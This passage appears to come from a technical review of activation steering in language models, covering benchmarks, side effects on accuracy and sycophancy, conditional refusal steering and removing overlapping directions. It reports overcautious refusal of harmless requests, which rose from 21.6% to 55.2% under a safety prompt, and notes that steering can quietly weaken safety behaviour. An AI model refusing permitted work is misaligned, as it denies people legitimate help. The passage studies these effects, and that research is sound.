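| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering the feature increased refusals far more than the prompt did, but it also made the model worse at subjects unrelated to safety. The steered model scored 36% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers found that it gave more wrong answers but did not refuse to answer test questions. On MMLU, it chose option C much more often than any other.

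To test whether the damage was specific to refusal, the researchers amplified a feature that made the model talk about Western philosophy. This could reduce accuracy even more. In one reply, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering also raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%.

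O'Brien and colleagues do not know what causes the damage. The rescaling effect would cause unspecific damage of this kind, but they did not test for it. Their setup may also have increased the damage. They used a small autoencoder and chose the layer where it trained best, rather than the one where steering worked best. Given Arad and colleagues' findings about layers, a feature from later in the network might need weaker steering.

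The system prompt left general ability almost unchanged but made the model overcautious. On a separate set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the unsteered model wrongly refused 21.6%. It refused 55.2% with the system prompt, and 36.4% and 45.6% with the two feature-steering settings.

### Behaviours that ability tests miss

Researchers who check for side effects usually test knowledge and reasoning, but Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of behaviours in *SteeringControl*. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on refusal, social bias or hallucination (making things up), then measured how each intervention affected the other two behaviours and ten more, including answering science questions, sycophancy, moral judgement, political opinions and claiming human traits.

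All five methods tested find a direction without training on the model's output. Contrastive activation addition, PCA and LAT each add a vector. A fourth method removes the difference-in-means direction, and the fifth removes it and then adds back the average amount found in examples without the behaviour.

The benchmark scores effectiveness as the share of possible improvement that steering achieves:

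(steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 60% to 80% gives 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. A second measure, entanglement, is how much scores on unsteered behaviours shift.

Removing the difference-in-means direction was the most effective method, but it also caused the most entanglement. Putting the average back was somewhat less effective and caused notably less entanglement. PCA was generally low on both effectiveness and entanglement. No method was best for every model and behaviour.

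Sycophancy and claims of human traits changed more than scores on TruthfulQA and the reasoning tests, which changed relatively little in most cases. A developer who followed the usual practice and checked only knowledge and reasoning would have concluded that most of these interventions had few side effects. These results matter a lot for controlling a chatbot's mood, because the behaviours that changed more are the ones closest to manner. However, Siu and colleagues did not steer emotion, and they used only 110 prompts for each social behaviour, which gives a single score a margin of error of up to about 9 percentage points.

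The benchmark's final version, *SteeringSafety*, adds a Gemma model and an eighteenth dataset. Social behaviours were again the most vulnerable, with scores falling by as much as 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted political opinions, from 21% to the right to 19% to the left, depending on the model. These are the most extreme results, but because the direction of the political shift differed between models, a developer can't test one model and assume the next will behave the same way.

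Steering can also weaken a model's safety behaviour while its general abilities look intact, so *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* concludes that the standard checks are not enough.

### Prompts and training on the same tests

Siu and colleagues did not test prompting or fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether steering is worse than the alternatives. Yang and colleagues made that comparison on the two Gemma 2 models, using eleven measures of side effects, including relevance to the user's instruction, fluency, knowledge, easy mathematics, social bias and refusals of harmless requests. For each measure, they divided the loss relative to the unsteered model by the measure's full range, then averaged the eleven results.

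In the larger model, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer edit raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across eleven measures. That average could mean that each measure fell by 12% of its range, or that two fell by 66% and the rest stayed the same.

The choice of weights could also have favoured prompting, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. They counted how often another method, at any strength, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting and had smaller side effects. When all weightings were equally likely, this happened in less than 0.2% of cases in either model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figure was 11% in the smaller model and 8% in the larger. Someone who cares only about mathematics and fluency, for example, might find a steering method that beats a prompt.

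The next table shows separate results for the smaller model. All numbers are changes on a scale from 0 to 2, and the other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
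| Fixed prompt naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| All-layer edit | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The prompt and the RePS vector added about the same amount of the concept, but the vector reduced relevance four times as much. Difference in means added a third as much of the concept as the prompt and did more damage on every measure. Fine-tuning also had side effects, mostly lower relevance. The wording of the prompt mattered too, since the fixed prompt reduced relevance nearly three times as much as the one written for each concept. The table omits sparse features because they barely raised the overall score in this model.

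A change of mood would probably reduce relevance less than these unrelated topics did. The losses of fluency are harder to explain by the choice of topics.

There is some evidence that prompts change neighbouring traits about as much as steering does. In a preliminary experiment on abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompting and steering features had comparable effects on topics other than the intended one. Ibrahim and colleagues' results for warmth, with prompting and with training, are consistent with this. Steering also seems to cause general damage by pushing activations outside their usual range. The prompt in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment caused hardly any such damage.

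### Weaker pushes

The simplest remedy is to steer less, since Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. The last part of the intended effect can bring especially large side effects. When O'Brien and colleagues lowered the clamped value of their feature from 12 to 10, refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 5 points and MMLU accuracy recovered by almost 23. But accuracy was still 10 points below the original, and clamping much lower would have given up most of the intended effect.

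Very weak steering sometimes improved scores it was not meant to change. In the smaller Gemma model, some vectors slightly raised MMLU accuracy, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If small disturbances helped in general, the reversed vectors would have helped too, so the improvements probably came from links between the concepts the vectors represent and the test.

Siu and colleagues limited side effects automatically by discarding any direction that changed the model's output probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Turning this filter off often made steering slightly more effective but also increased entanglement. The filter needs no labels for the behaviours it protects, so it suits label-free steering. However, it can miss a change in sycophancy if ordinary instructions give the model little chance to flatter anyone.

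### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector does no harm on inputs where nobody adds it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used a second vector *c* as a switch:

*h*′ = *h* + *f* × *αv*

Here *f* is 1 if the cosine similarity between *h* and its projection on *c* exceeds a threshold *θ*, and 0 otherwise. With *c* = (0.6, 0.8) and *θ* = 0.9, the activation (7, 6) has a similarity of 0.98 and receives the whole vector, while (2, 1) has a similarity of 0.89 and receives nothing. A small difference near the threshold can therefore decide whether the whole vector is added or none of it. Once the similarity exceeds *θ* during a reply, the method adds the vector for the rest of that reply, so a false alarm affects more than one token.

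Ordinary steering with a refusal vector made models refuse harmless and harmful requests alike. The conditional version was much more selective.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

The harmless requests were everyday instructions from the same collection as the harmless training examples. They are easier to tell apart from harmful requests than a question about killing a Python process is, so mistakes may be more common in practice.

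The switch also needs labels, so steering a label-free unit with it is no longer label-free control. Lee and colleagues used 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones to compute *c*, then searched for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separated the two groups. In Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

In Siu and colleagues' benchmark, conditional steering produced most of the best tradeoffs between effectiveness and entanglement. It often reduced entanglement a lot and effectiveness only slightly. However, it lost some large reductions in hallucination that unrestricted steering had achieved in Llama.

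When steering is used to set a chatbot's mood, a switch that turns it off for some replies could keep a cheerful chatbot from being cheerful about a death. But the switch couldn't prevent any loss of accuracy in the replies that are supposed to be cheerful, because steering would stay on for those.

Steering can vary from token to token within a reply. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steers only tokens whose activations are not already on the desired side of a boundary. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a newer Qwen model, this preserved general abilities better than adding the same vector to every token. The boundary comes from a classifier trained on labelled data. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) needed less supervision because it found a gender direction without labelled data. It reduced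 gender bias by steering each activation according to its projection onto that direction.

### Removing the overlap

If a steering vector *v* overlaps with a direction *u* that should stay put, and both have length one, one can subtract the shared part:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*

Adding any multiple of *v*′ leaves the projection on *u* unchanged, but the more *u* and *v* overlap, the less a push of a given length moves along *v*. The table starts from a push of strength 8. Its last column gives the length of the push needed to restore the full movement of 8 along *v* without changing the projection on *u*.

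| Cosine between *v* and *u* | Movement along *v* after subtracting | Length needed for a movement of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.28 | 8.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.88 | 13.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 25.6 |

Subtracting the unwanted direction removes little of the intended effect when its cosine with the steering direction is 0.3. At 0.95, subtraction removes most of the effect, and restoring it takes a push more than three times as long, which again risks leaving the usual range. If a model represents warmth and sycophancy in nearly the same direction, subtraction can't produce much of one without the other.

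Some overlap can be removed with little loss. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that the part of a steering vector responsible for lost safety contributes little to the intended effect. Its method removes that part while preserving the effect and limiting false refusals. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* takes a more general approach. It looks for the push that causes the least expected shift in other directions, and accounts for shifts doing more damage in some directions than in others.

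Subtraction protects only the directions that researchers have thought to look for and found, and finding each one usually requires labels. A researcher steering opinions on abortion would have little reason to protect opinions on immigration until they shifted too. Even subtracting every relevant direction wouldn't be enough, because later layers can connect traits whose directions are perpendicular at the layer being steered. Researchers still have to test the steered model on behaviours far from the intended one.
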